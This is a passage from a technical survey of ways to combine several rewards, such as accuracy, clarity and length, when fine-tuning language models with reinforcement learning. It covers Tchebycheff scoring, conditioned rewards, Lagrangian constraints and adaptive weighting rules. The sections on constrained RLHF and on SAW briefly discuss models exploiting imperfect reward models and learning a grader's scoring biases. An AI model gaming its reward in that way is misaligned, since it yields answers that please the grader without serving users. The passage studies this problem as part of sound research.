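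Tchebycheff scoring, named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, measures how far each reward falls short of the best attainable value $z_i^*$, multiplies each shortfall by a weight $\lambda_i$ and counts only the largest result:

$$s = -\max_i\, \lambda_i\,(z_i^* - r_i)$$

With $z_i^* = 1$ for both objectives, this rule ranks C first when the weight on accuracy is between 0.375 and 0.625. Above that range A wins, and below it B wins, so developers can use the weights to express a preference. Qiu and colleagues recommend the rule for this reason, but they apply it to average rewards. The coin-flip then beats C because its largest weighted shortfall is 0.25, compared with 0.30 for C. Lu and Jiang score each answer separately, as in the table.

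The smooth version replaces the maximum with a formula that takes all the shortfalls into account:

$$s = -\mu \log \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{\lambda_i\,(z_i^* - r_i)}{\mu}\right)$$

A small $\mu$ makes the rule behave like the maximum, and a large $\mu$ makes it rank answers like a weighted sum. In the example, C comes first only while $\mu$ is below about 0.6. The smooth version also breaks the tie that the minimum leaves, because raising the higher reward always improves the score a little. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the smooth version for resource-allocation problems with non-convex fronts, where the trained policies run deterministically. The smooth version doesn't prevent interference, and in Lu and Jiang's trials accuracy still fell by at least 0.10 from its peak on two Qwen2.5 models.

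Another option is to apply a concave function, one that rises less and less steeply, to each reward before adding them. A gain in a low reward then counts for more than an equal gain in a high one. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) uses welfare functions in a similar way to balance objectives.

C wins only if the function curves enough. With equal weights, $2f(0.4)$ must exceed $f(0) + f(1)$. With the square root, C wins by 1.26 to 1. The function $f(r) = r^{0.9}$ is also concave, but C loses by 0.88 to 1.

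The log-sigmoid suits learned reward models, whose scores have no upper limit:

$$f(r) = -\log\left(1 + e^{-k(r - c)}\right)$$

The curve is nearly flat well above the threshold $c$ and falls almost in a straight line well below it. The table uses $c = 0.3$ and $k = 10$. With $c = 0$ and $k = 1$, the curve is too gentle between 0 and 1, and A and B score higher than C again. Developers have to choose the threshold, for example by using the score of an acceptable reference answer.

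Any of these rules can lower the average scores. In the example, the uniform starting model averages 0.47 on both objectives. Training on the minimum reduces both averages to 0.40, while training with equal weights raises them to 0.48. A developer who chooses the minimum because readers need balanced answers should expect lower average scores even when training works as intended.

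## Making accuracy a condition or a constraint

A clear explanation that ends in the wrong price may be worthless to the reader, so a developer may want to put accuracy first without deciding how much clarity would make up for a loss of accuracy. A conditioned reward does this for each answer by rewarding clarity only if the answer is correct. A constraint applies to average accuracy, which training must keep at or above a minimum while raising clarity as far as it can.

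### Paying for clarity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues give a general formula for making one reward conditional on another. For clarity conditioned on accuracy, with a threshold $t$, it is

$$\tilde r_{cla} = \begin{cases} r_{cla} & \text{if } r_{acc} \geq t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the coat example, weights of 0.3 on accuracy and 0.7 on clarity gave the clear but wrong answer C an advantage of +0.85 and the dense but correct answer A an advantage of −0.25. With the conditioned reward and the same weights, the wrong answers C and D both score 0, while the correct answers A and B score 0.44 and 0.72. The advantages become +0.49 for A, +1.40 for B and −0.95 for C and D. As long as accuracy has some weight, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

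The covariance law shows why this protects accuracy. Suppose both rewards are 0 or 1, a share $p$ of the answers to a prompt are correct, and a share $q$ are both correct and clear. Then

$$\text{Cov}(r_{acc}, \tilde r_{cla}) = q - pq = q(1-p)$$

This is never negative, so under the law's assumptions a small update can't lower accuracy on the prompts it trains on. The protection is weaker if accuracy is a graded score. With a threshold of 0.8, answers scoring 0.8 and 1.0 both qualify, and greater clarity can still outweigh the difference in accuracy.

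Liu and colleagues tested the idea on the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model received the reward for staying within 4,000 tokens only when its final answer was correct. The table shows results with equal weights, on AIME and averaged over all five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | AIME: accuracy | AIME: too long | Average: accuracy | Average: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
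| None (starting model) | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO, conditioned | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% | 4.9% |

With GDPO, conditioning raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points, to above the starting model's, a gain of between one and two problems in a set of 30. The average gain over the five benchmarks was 1.6 points. Conditioning also reduced the early drop in correctness during training but didn't remove it.

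The drawback of the condition was that answers got longer. Under the plain sum with equal weights, a correct answer over the length limit and a wrong answer within it each scored one point. With the condition, the long correct answer still scored one point but the short wrong one scored zero, so extra length raised the reward whenever it helped the model solve the problem.

Simply lowering the weight on length raised AIME accuracy to at most 54.7%. Liu and colleagues didn't try weights below 0.25, so a much smaller weight might have come closer to 57.7%.

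The condition also made the effect of the length weight more predictable than in the earlier sweep. As the length weight fell from 1.0 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, GRPO's share of over-long answers on AIME rose from 29.2% to 38.3%, 43.8% and 51.2%. GDPO's share also rose at every step, but unevenly, from 12.3% to 31.9%, 32.1% and 32.8%.

Liu and colleagues also used a conditioned length reward for programming. Accuracy was the share of tests passed, and only programs that passed every test could earn the length reward. GDPO raised average pass rates on four benchmarks from 28–47% to 48–71%, and cut the share of over-long answers from at least 74% to at most 18%. They didn't run a version without the condition, so its contribution is unclear.

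*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes conditional length penalties as a key strategy for protecting reasoning quality. Making a reward conditional on accuracy is less useful when the model is rarely right. If clarity is rewarded only in correct answers and only 5% of answers are correct, the other 95% score 0 for clarity however well they read. A rollout group of 16 then has a 44% chance of containing no correct answer, and so providing no signal on either objective. It has a 37% chance of containing exactly one correct answer and only a 19% chance of containing the two or more needed for training to favour the clearer ones. A developer could train on accuracy alone first and add the conditional reward once the model is right more often.

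### Setting a minimum accuracy

A constraint states the aim as a target. The developer chooses a minimum accuracy $c$ and maximizes average clarity, $J_{cla}$, subject to $J_{acc} \geq c$. The Lagrangian method combines the two into one expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_{cla}(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(J_{acc}(\pi) - c\big), \qquad \lambda \geq 0$$

For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the model trains on $r_{cla} + \lambda r_{acc}$. The multiplier is therefore a weight on accuracy, and accuracy's share of the total weight is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. After each round of training, the program measures accuracy and adjusts the multiplier with step size $\eta$:

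$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(c - J_{acc})\big)$$

If the target is 0.80, accuracy is 0.74 and the step size is 0.5, the shortfall is 0.06 and the multiplier grows by 0.03.

The next steps depend on how accuracy responds to the multiplier. Suppose each update changes accuracy by a tenth of the gap between the multiplier and 1, so accuracy holds steady when the multiplier is 1. The following sequence starts from a multiplier of 1.

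| Update | Accuracy before | Shortfall | Multiplier after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.060 | 1.030 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.743 | 0.057 | 1.059 | 0.749 |
| 3 | 0.749 | 0.051 | 1.084 | 0.757 |
| 7 | 0.793 | 0.007 | 1.135 | 0.807 |
| 14 | 0.860 | −0.060 | 1.001 | 0.860 |
| 21 | 0.807 | −0.007 | 0.865 | 0.794 |
| 28 | 0.740 | 0.060 | 0.999 | 0.740 |

The multiplier adds up past shortfalls, so it is highest just as accuracy reaches the target. It keeps pushing accuracy up, to 0.86, reducing clarity, and then drops so far that accuracy falls back to 0.74. In this example the oscillation never dies out, and cutting the step size to a quarter only lengthens the cycle from 28 updates to about 56. Real training may damp the swings, but delay makes them larger. If the multiplier responded to accuracy from one update earlier, the swings here would roughly double with each cycle.

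The opposite problem arises when the model can't reach the target. If accuracy stays at 0.74 whatever its weight, the multiplier grows by 0.03 at every update. After 1,000 updates it has risen from 1 to 31, leaving clarity with about 3% of the total weight. Even if accuracy later rises to 0.83, the multiplier falls by only 0.015 per update and takes 2,000 updates to return to 1. An upper limit on the multiplier prevents this build-up, although the model still misses the target.

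A constraint on average accuracy also guarantees little about individual answers. In the earlier three-answer example, the clearest policy with an average accuracy of 0.80 gives the correct but unreadable answer A 80% of the time and the readable but wrong answer B 20% of the time. A moving multiplier can steer training towards this mixture. If the developer wants every answer that readers find clear to be correct as well, a conditioned reward is a closer match.

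### Safe RLHF and constrained RLHF

Researchers first applied multipliers to language models mainly for safety. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, with positive harm scores for harmful answers and negative scores for harmless ones. They wanted every answer to have a harm score of zero or less, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead. A few very safe answers can therefore offset a harmful one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) also distinguishes between making each answer safe and limiting the expected harm score.

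Dai and colleagues updated the logarithm of the multiplier, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit:

$$\ln \lambda \leftarrow \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,J_C$$

This keeps the multiplier positive but slows its recovery from low values. With a step size of 0.01 and an excess cost of 2, a multiplier of 1 grows by about 0.02, while a multiplier of 0.1 grows by about 0.0002. They estimated the cost with a moving average, which reduces noise but adds delay. They also divided the combined loss by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier wouldn't enlarge the whole update.

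The researchers compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 to judge each trained model's answers against the starting model's. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the moving multiplier. The next weight tested was 5, so the comparison doesn't rule out a good fixed weight between 2 and 5.

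Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators rated the final model more helpful than the original. Each round added new preference data, and the last two added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier. Dai and colleagues set the cost limit by hand, at 0 for the first round and −3 for the other two.

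In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024, first released in 2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues used constraints to stop a model from exploiting imperfect rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching its intent. Raising either reward improved an independent evaluation score only up to a point, which they called the proxy point and used as the constraint threshold.

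The most successful version kept the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to equal its threshold. It scored higher than training with fixed weights when both approaches had ten preliminary runs for tuning. Setting the thresholds 10% too high or too low reduced performance. A second version, which maximized rewards while keeping them below their thresholds, did worse, probably because training was less stable. The evaluation score was an average of other automatic text measures, so the experiment doesn't show that people preferred the results.

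Moskovitz and colleagues' approach could help when a clarity reward checks only for step words. A developer could stop rewarding higher scores once they no longer track what readers understand. But finding that point requires a better measure of clarity, at least for a sample of responses.

To stabilize the multipliers, they also bounded them and used little or no momentum (carrying part of earlier updates forward), because momentum kept multipliers high for too long after the model had met a constraint. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a similar delay from the smooth function they used as a bound, and replaces it with clipping between −1 and 1. Even in the idealized case, the standard theory guarantees only that the average of the policies and multipliers over training converges, not that the final model does. *Provable Last-Iterate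 Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the update to address this gap. It also keeps fixed preference weights for the objectives without constraints, so a developer could weight clarity and conciseness by hand and use a multiplier only for accuracy.

### Multipliers with GRPO

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that a multiplier can lose its effect if developers apply it before GRPO normalizes the total. For example, when responses to a hard prompt differ only in clarity, raising the multiplier on accuracy doesn't weaken the push towards clarity, because the normalization cancels the weights.

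Girgis and colleagues therefore standardize the reward and each constraint separately before applying the multipliers. This is the same order as in GDPO, but with weights that respond to constraint violations. The weights also sum to one, so with a single constraint, a weight of 0.9 on accuracy leaves 0.1 for clarity, even on prompts where only clarity varies. They acknowledge that standardizing changes the original constrained objective, so the method is more stable but doesn't solve exactly the same problem.

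Each constraint in their method is a yes-or-no test with a permitted failure rate. A limit of 0.20 on wrong answers is the same as an accuracy target of 0.80. They tested the method in a simple grid world, on simulated driving and on mathematics, and report that it kept to the limits more closely while maintaining or improving task performance.

### Shorter answers with an accuracy target

Work on shortening mathematical reasoning has come closest to imposing a constraint on accuracy. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) minimized the length budget for each question while requiring the model to solve that question in at least 80% of attempts. They started from the multiplier update described above but replaced it with a switch, because a gradually changing multiplier needs careful tuning and more training time than is practical.

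If the model met the accuracy target on a question in the previous round, the program cuts that question's budget by the difference in length between the longest and median correct answers. Otherwise, the budget returns to the maximum of 16,000 tokens. For example, if the longest correct answer has 8,000 tokens and the median has 5,000, the program cuts the budget by 3,000. Hard questions keep a large budget even when the model does well on easy ones, which an overall accuracy target wouldn't ensure.

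Gao and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote answers 65% shorter and became 15% more accurate, averaged over five benchmarks. They accept using accuracy from the previous round because accuracy usually rises during fine-tuning, so the old figure should be a cautious estimate. If shortening the budget lowers accuracy, however, the old figure will be too high. They also warn that the budget could oscillate if correct answers were all about the same length, but in the models they checked, the longest correct answers were two to three times as long as the shortest.

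Other methods make the adjustment gradually. *Thinking Fast and Right* (Su and Cardie, 2025) raises the length penalty while accuracy is above a reference level and lowers it when accuracy falls below that level. *AALC* (2025) includes accuracy on validation problems in the reward, which is safer than relying on training problems the model may have memorized.

*Leash* (2025) reverses the priorities by making length the constraint. Its multiplier controls the penalty on answers that exceed a length limit, and the model improves accuracy within that limit. On two models, it reduced answer length by about 60% on average while preserving and sometimes improving accuracy. This suits a service with a strict token limit, but when a hard problem needs more tokens than the limit allows, the multiplier rises to enforce the limit even if accuracy falls.

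### Choosing and checking the threshold

With a multiplier, the weight is calculated automatically, but people still have to choose the threshold. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that the multiplier rose while the model exceeded its cost limit and fell afterwards, as intended. Loosening the limit made the model more helpful and less harmless. The researchers settled on a limit of 1.495 because it gave a good trade-off, so in effect they tuned a threshold instead of a weight.

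An accuracy rate is easier to discuss than a learned cost of 1.495. The people responsible for a homework tutor or a drug-dosage service can say how many wrong answers they would accept, ideally with advice from teachers or pharmacists, and the training team can say whether the model can meet that standard. Training the model on accuracy alone gives a rough upper limit. Lu and Jiang's small model ended at 0.535 on MATH-500 when accuracy was its only reward, so a target of 0.80 would have driven the multiplier up indefinitely.

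The developer then needs to check the finished model on held-out questions, using a grader that marks wrong answers as wrong even when they are fluent. A score of 84% on 100 questions doesn't establish that the true rate is above 80%, because the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 78%. With the same score on 400 questions, the lower end is about 81%. The overall rate can also hide weak areas. A model that correctly answers 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones scores 80% overall if two thirds of the questions are easy. Hard or high-stakes questions may therefore need their own thresholds.

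Some successors to Safe RLHF add a guarantee or change how they enforce the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a probabilistic guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty on the shortfall avoids oscillation, but it must be large enough. In the example with answers A and B, a penalty of 2 per unit of shortfall makes an accuracy of 0.80 optimal, while a penalty of 0.5 makes it better to give only the clear, wrong answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model generates an answer.

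## Weights that follow training statistics

A multiplier adjusts a weight in response to a target that people have chosen. Other rules set the weights from statistics that training produces anyway, such as the average of each reward, its spread or its covariance with the total. They don't need a separate gradient for each objective, so they add little computation to training. Once the model has nearly mastered an objective, some of these rules reduce its weight, but at least one may increase it.

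### SAW: more weight for the reward with more relative spread

*SAW* starts from the fact that a model learns its objectives at different speeds. Once nearly every answer is clear, the remaining differences in the clarity scores may be mostly noise, while the accuracy scores still separate good answers from bad ones. The rule measures this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a reward divided by its mean, and gives each reward its share of the total:

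$$CV_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{CV_k}{\sum_j CV_j}$$

The training program recalculates both numbers at every step from all the answers in the current batch, without using values from earlier steps. If a reward can be negative, the program first subtracts that reward's lowest possible value. The weights multiply the raw rewards under GRPO and the standardized rewards under GDPO. Developers can also multiply these weights by fixed priority weights.

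The GRPO example, one of two with four answers each, shows the problem the rule is meant to solve. Scores that fit the published figures are 0.94, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97 on a nearly mastered reward, and 0.04, 0, 0 and 0 on a reward the model has just begun to earn. The totals are 0.98, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97. The first answer, the only one to score on the new skill, gets an advantage of zero, while the second gets +1.63 because of a small fluctuation in the old skill. If these four answers were the whole batch, SAW would put 99% of the weight on the new skill, and the first answer's advantage would be +1.73.

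In the GDPO example, the first answer scores only 0.05 below the average on the mastered reward, and the second only 0.05 above it. Standardizing turns these differences into −1.41 and +1.41. On the other reward, the first answer gets +1.73 and the rest get −0.58. The second answer therefore has the higher total, 0.84 to 0.32, although it leads the first only on the mastered reward, where the difference is noise. SAW puts the first answer back ahead by giving the mastered reward about 2% of the weight.

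Both examples assume the small differences are noise. That is reasonable for a clarity grader that can't reliably distinguish 0.97 from 1.00. But if a program checks answers against known solutions and 98% are correct, the other 2% are real mistakes, and SAW still reduces the weight on accuracy.

### What SAW gained on tool calling and summaries

The SAW researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on the same kind of tool-calling task that Liu and colleagues used, with one reward for correct calls and one for following the required format. The table shows overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. GRPO and GDPO used equal fixed weights.

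| Model | Start | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 31.25% | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| 3 billion parameters | 34.57% | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |

The gains range from 0.08 to 1.04 percentage points. Each figure averages four evaluations of a trained model, which reduces noise from sampling answers but not differences between training runs. *SAW* doesn't state how many times the researchers trained each model. The differences between runs could be large. Liu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model five times with each method and found GDPO 1.7 points ahead of GRPO, whereas in *SAW* it is 0.7 points behind. A gain of 0.08 points is too small to interpret.

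In the training curves for the GRPO run with equal weights, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, when the format reward had barely begun to rise. SAW therefore moved weight from correctness to format, and the model learned the format sooner, while correctness rose about as fast as it had with equal weights. The shift did no visible harm, but the correctness reward had levelled off in a model that went on to score about 34% on the benchmark. The low coefficient of variation meant that the training scores had become similar, even though the model still had much to learn about calling tools correctly.

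A language model graded summaries of Reddit posts from 0 to 10 for quality (accuracy and coverage) and for conciseness. Adding SAW to GRPO raised quality from 8.71 to 9.15 and conciseness from 9.49 to 9.65. Adding it to GDPO raised quality from 9.10 to 9.35 and conciseness by only 0.02. The same grader supplied the rewards and the test scores, so part of the gain may come from the model learning the grader's scoring biases. Neither task included a run with unequal fixed weights, such as a larger weight on quality throughout training.

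The calculation itself is cheap. On tool calling, SAW lengthened each training step by at most 2.7%.

### Where the coefficient of variation misleads

For a 0-or-1 reward that the model earns on a fraction $p$ of its answers, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. It is 0.23 at a pass rate of 95%, 1 at 50%, and about 10 at 1%. If a faulty grader gives a score of 1 to a random 1% of answers, its reward gets 91% of the weight when paired with a clarity reward that has a 50% pass rate. If the grader never awards a point, its reward has zero spread and therefore gets zero weight.

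The statistic also depends on where the scale starts, as *SAW* acknowledges. Scores that average 4 with a standard deviation of 1 have a coefficient of 0.25. If the grader's scale goes down to −10, the program adds 10 to every score, which raises the average to 14 and lowers the coefficient to 0.07, even though the answers and their ranking are the same. Learned reward models often have no fixed minimum, so *SAW* suggests using the lowest score in the batch, which can change from step to step.

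SAW's weights don't depend on a reward's units, because multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change its coefficient of variation. Under GRPO, however, SAW's effect still depends on the units, because the weights multiply raw rewards, whose spread depends on the grader's scale. Only the GDPO version of SAW removes this dependence.

### DVAO: the same balance with a different divisor

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, use the standard deviation without dividing by the mean, and they measure it within each rollout group. Their rule starts from the separately standardized rewards $z_k$ and multiplies each fixed weight $w_k$ by the spread of its reward on that prompt:

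$$A_{DVAO} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k\, z_k}{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k}$$

They describe this as giving more weight to objectives with a stronger learning signal. But $z_k$ is the reward's distance from the group average divided by $\sigma_k$, so multiplying by $\sigma_k$ undoes the standardization. The numerator is then the ordinary weighted sum minus its group average, $s - \bar s$, an identity that appears in the proofs in *DVAO*. GRPO has the same numerator:

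$$A_{GRPO} = \frac{s - \bar s}{\sigma_s}, \qquad A_{DVAO} = \frac{s - \bar s}{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k}$$

On any one prompt, therefore, DVAO ranks the answers exactly as GRPO does with fixed weights, and the balance between accuracy and clarity is the same. What changes is how much each prompt counts. The ratio of the two advantages is $\sigma_s / \sum_k w_k\sigma_k$, which is 1 when the rewards rise and fall together and smaller otherwise. For two rewards with equal effective weights and a correlation of $\rho$, it is

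$$\frac{A_{DVAO}}{A_{GRPO}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

The advantage is 0.71 times GRPO's with no correlation, 0.5 times with a correlation of −0.5, and 0.22 times with a correlation of −0.9.

In the coat example with equal weights, accuracy and clarity have a correlation of −0.30. DVAO multiplies every advantage by 0.61, so the correct and fairly clear answer B drops from +1.18 to +0.72 and the muddled wrong answer D rises from −1.57 to −0.96. The clear but wrong answer C stays at zero.

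This damping may be useful. When accuracy and clarity oppose each other, their sum hardly varies, and GRPO enlarges whatever difference is left by dividing by that small spread. DVAO divides by the spreads of the separate rewards, which stay large. The damping doesn't help on prompts where every answer is wrong and only clarity varies, because the two divisors are equal there and the weight on clarity cancels just as it does in GRPO. These clarity-only prompts gain relative influence under DVAO, because it leaves their updates at full size while shrinking those from prompts with conflicting rewards.

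Jiang and colleagues also prove that the effect of one reward on DVAO's advantage depends on the answer's overall result, and present this as regularization across objectives. They contrast DVAO with separate normalization, where each reward's effect depends only on that reward. The same calculation for plain GRPO gives a similar dependence, so the property doesn't distinguish DVAO from an ordinary weighted sum.

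### DVAO against plain reward combination

GRPO on summed rewards is the most relevant baseline because it differs from DVAO only in the divisor. Jiang and colleagues tested both on mathematics, with a 4,000-token limit, and on tool calling. All runs in the table used equal weights and groups of 16 answers. Compliance is the share of answers within the length limit or in the required format.

| Task and model | Summed rewards: accuracy | Summed rewards: compliance | DVAO: accuracy | DVAO: compliance |
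|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 39.0% | 96.4% | 42.2% | 99.9% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 46.3% | 98.7% | 47.5% | 99.9% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0% | 60.5% | 56.7% | 76.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.4% | 76.4% | 63.0% | 79.2% |

DVAO had better averages on both measures in all four rows. On the two single-turn parts of the tool-calling test, however, the 7-billion-parameter model followed the format more often with summed rewards (87.6% versus 77.9% with DVAO on one part, and 96.1% versus 95.1% on the other). DVAO's lead in average compliance came from conversations with several turns.

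The researchers also repeated the comparison with accuracy weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, using the smaller model for each task, and report that DVAO's results formed the best front. This is stronger evidence than a comparison at equal weights alone, because one badly chosen weight can't explain the result. The result is also consistent with the algebra, since the developer's fixed weights still set the balance on each prompt under DVAO.

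The size of the gains calls for caution. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many times they trained each model. Their GDPO runs in mathematics ended at 13.4% and 14.7% accuracy, far below the untrained models' 25.8% and 33.3%. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found GDPO more accurate than GRPO in most of their mathematics comparisons. Separate normalization without GDPO's batch step reached 38.8% and 45.4%, so that step probably went wrong in this set-up.

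The tool-calling scores also differ widely between research teams. Both this team and the SAW team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on summed rewards with the same 4,000 examples. On the leaderboard's "non-live" questions, one team reports 79.9% and the other 35.9%. Even the untrained model scores 47.1% in one paper and 35.1% in the other. Differences in training and evaluation evidently affect the scores far more than SAW, which added 0.08 to 1.04 points.

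DVAO might help because it damps conflicting prompts, or because its smaller average advantage acts like a lower learning rate, although the optimizer used here, AdamW, cancels most of any uniform change in gradient size. A control run that shrinks GRPO's advantages by the same average amount on every prompt could separate the two explanations.

### COVER: a weight that rises when covariance is low

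COVER turns Lu and Jiang's covariance law into a controller. For each prompt, it calculates the covariance between an objective's reward and the answers' advantages, after the same adjustment and clipping that GRPO applies to its updates. It averages the result over the batch to get $c_m$ and smooths it over time. If the smoothed value $\bar c_m$ is below a target $c_m^*$, the weight $\lambda_m$ goes up:

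$$\bar c_m \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\bar c_m + \tau\, c_m, \qquad \ln\lambda_m \leftarrow \ln\lambda_m + \eta\,\max(0,\ c_m^* - \bar c_m)$$

The rule only raises weights and never lowers them. An objective can lose influence only when another one's weight rises.

On MATH-500, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base for accuracy, clarity and conciseness and varied the covariance target for accuracy. The results are averages of three runs, and the drop is peak accuracy minus final accuracy.

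| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Drop | Conciseness | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal fixed weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.10 | 34% | 0.352 | 0.158 | 0.968 | 108 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

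At the highest target, COVER cut the drop from 0.149 to 0.101 and raised final accuracy by 0.077. Answers became longer, which fits the earlier evidence that extreme shortening caused most of the damage.

It is less clear whether the controller's feedback produced the gain. The smoothed covariance for accuracy usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16. Targets inside that range made no difference. Targets of 0.20 and above were out of reach, so the weight rose at every step. With a target of 0.40 and a covariance in the usual range, the shortfall stays between 0.24 and 0.35, so the logarithm of the weight rises at a fairly steady rate. A schedule fixed before training could produce much the same weight curve.

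A fixed weight might have done as well. In the earlier example with four answers and three rewards, accuracy kept improving with any fixed weight above one half. Lu and Jiang's ablation tests fixed weights on IFEval, the instruction-following test, but not on MATH-500, where the obvious comparison would hold accuracy's weight at 74% from the start.

There they fixed each weight at its average over a COVER run, which was 0.34 for helpfulness, 0.35 for following instructions and 0.31 for conciseness. The model scored 0.676 on following instructions, against 0.714 under COVER, and they suggest that the timing of the weight changes matters. But the fixed weights gave higher helpfulness, 0.764 against 0.729, so the two runs also made different trade-offs. The fixed weights are almost equal, yet helpfulness was 0.049 higher than with exactly equal weights, so a difference of 0.038 in following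 instructions could easily be chance.

Results on other tasks show how the controller can go wrong:

- On the Python tasks in MBPP, it raised the weight on passing the tests from 50% to 63% and cut the drop from 0.141 to 0.090. Conciseness fell from 0.864 to 0.720.
- On the news summaries in XSum, the weight on coverage rose at every step and ended at about 68% of the total, but coverage still collapsed from 0.246 to 0.053.
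- On the safety data, harmlessness was already 0.999 before training. Its reward hardly varied, so its covariance was close to zero and COVER raised its weight at every step, to about 70% of the total.

The safety result comes from an ambiguity in the covariance signal, which is low both when other objectives are pushing a reward down and when the reward has no room left to rise. On GSM8K, the controller raised the weight on accuracy from 33% to 44%, mostly after accuracy had levelled off. Final accuracy was 0.830, compared with 0.848 under equal weights, so the extra weight made little difference.

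### Two rules from Quark's medical model

*Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a medical question-answering model at the Chinese company Alibaba. The rewards cover correctness, usefulness, users' reactions and format, among other things. To put them on one scale, the researchers measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on answers the model gave before reinforcement learning, and used those constants throughout training. Ichihara and colleagues had similar success with fixed constants in translation.

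The researchers first tried to make all rewards contribute equally. If $\bar r_k$ is the average of reward $k$ in the batch and there are $K$ rewards, its contribution and the weight update are

$$P_k = \frac{w_k\,\bar r_k}{\sum_j w_j\,\bar r_j}, \qquad w_k \leftarrow w_k - \alpha\left(P_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The rule skipped any update that would take a weight outside set bounds, and any update made while the total reward was negative. Even so, the rewards swung up and down. When the model quickly learned a format, the rule cut the format reward's weight and shifted the emphasis to harder skills that the model couldn't yet improve. The model then forgot the format, the weight went back up and the cycle repeated. Between steps 200 and 400, the model almost stopped calling the image search it was supposed to use, and its honesty score fell sharply.

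The formula has a flaw that Xu and colleagues don't discuss. GRPO subtracts each group's average, so a format reward that every answer earns has a large average but no effect on training. Another problem is that the normalization puts every average near zero at the start, so the rule makes large changes in response to tiny differences. For example, if two rewards have equal weights and averages of 0.010 and −0.008, their contributions are 5 and −4.

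The replacement multiplies a base weight by three factors and keeps the result within limits:

$$w_k = w_k^{base}\; e^{\alpha \max(0,\,T_k - \bar s_k)}\; e^{\beta \max(0,\,0.5 - \bar p_k)}\; \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k}|C_{kj}|}$$

The difficulty factor grows as the average score $\bar s_k$ falls further below a target $T_k$. The pessimism factor takes effect when the average confidence $\bar p_k$ is below 0.5, where confidence is the reward converted to a probability. The redundancy factor shrinks a reward's weight if that reward correlates strongly with others, so that several similar format checks don't add up to one dominant objective.

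With $\alpha = 2$, for example, an accuracy of 0.74 and a target of 0.80 give a difficulty factor of 1.13. The factor stays at 1.13 if accuracy stays at 0.74. Unlike a multiplier, it doesn't accumulate past shortfalls, but it may settle at a value too low for accuracy to reach the target.

The other two factors are less suited to their purposes. Xu and colleagues introduced the pessimism factor because averages can hide rare but dangerous errors, but the factor is itself based on an average. If 95 of 100 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and the other five have zero, the average is 0.855 and the factor stays at 1. The redundancy factor uses the absolute value of the correlation, so it treats conflicting rewards like duplicates. With only two objectives, it reduces both weights equally, so their balance doesn't change.

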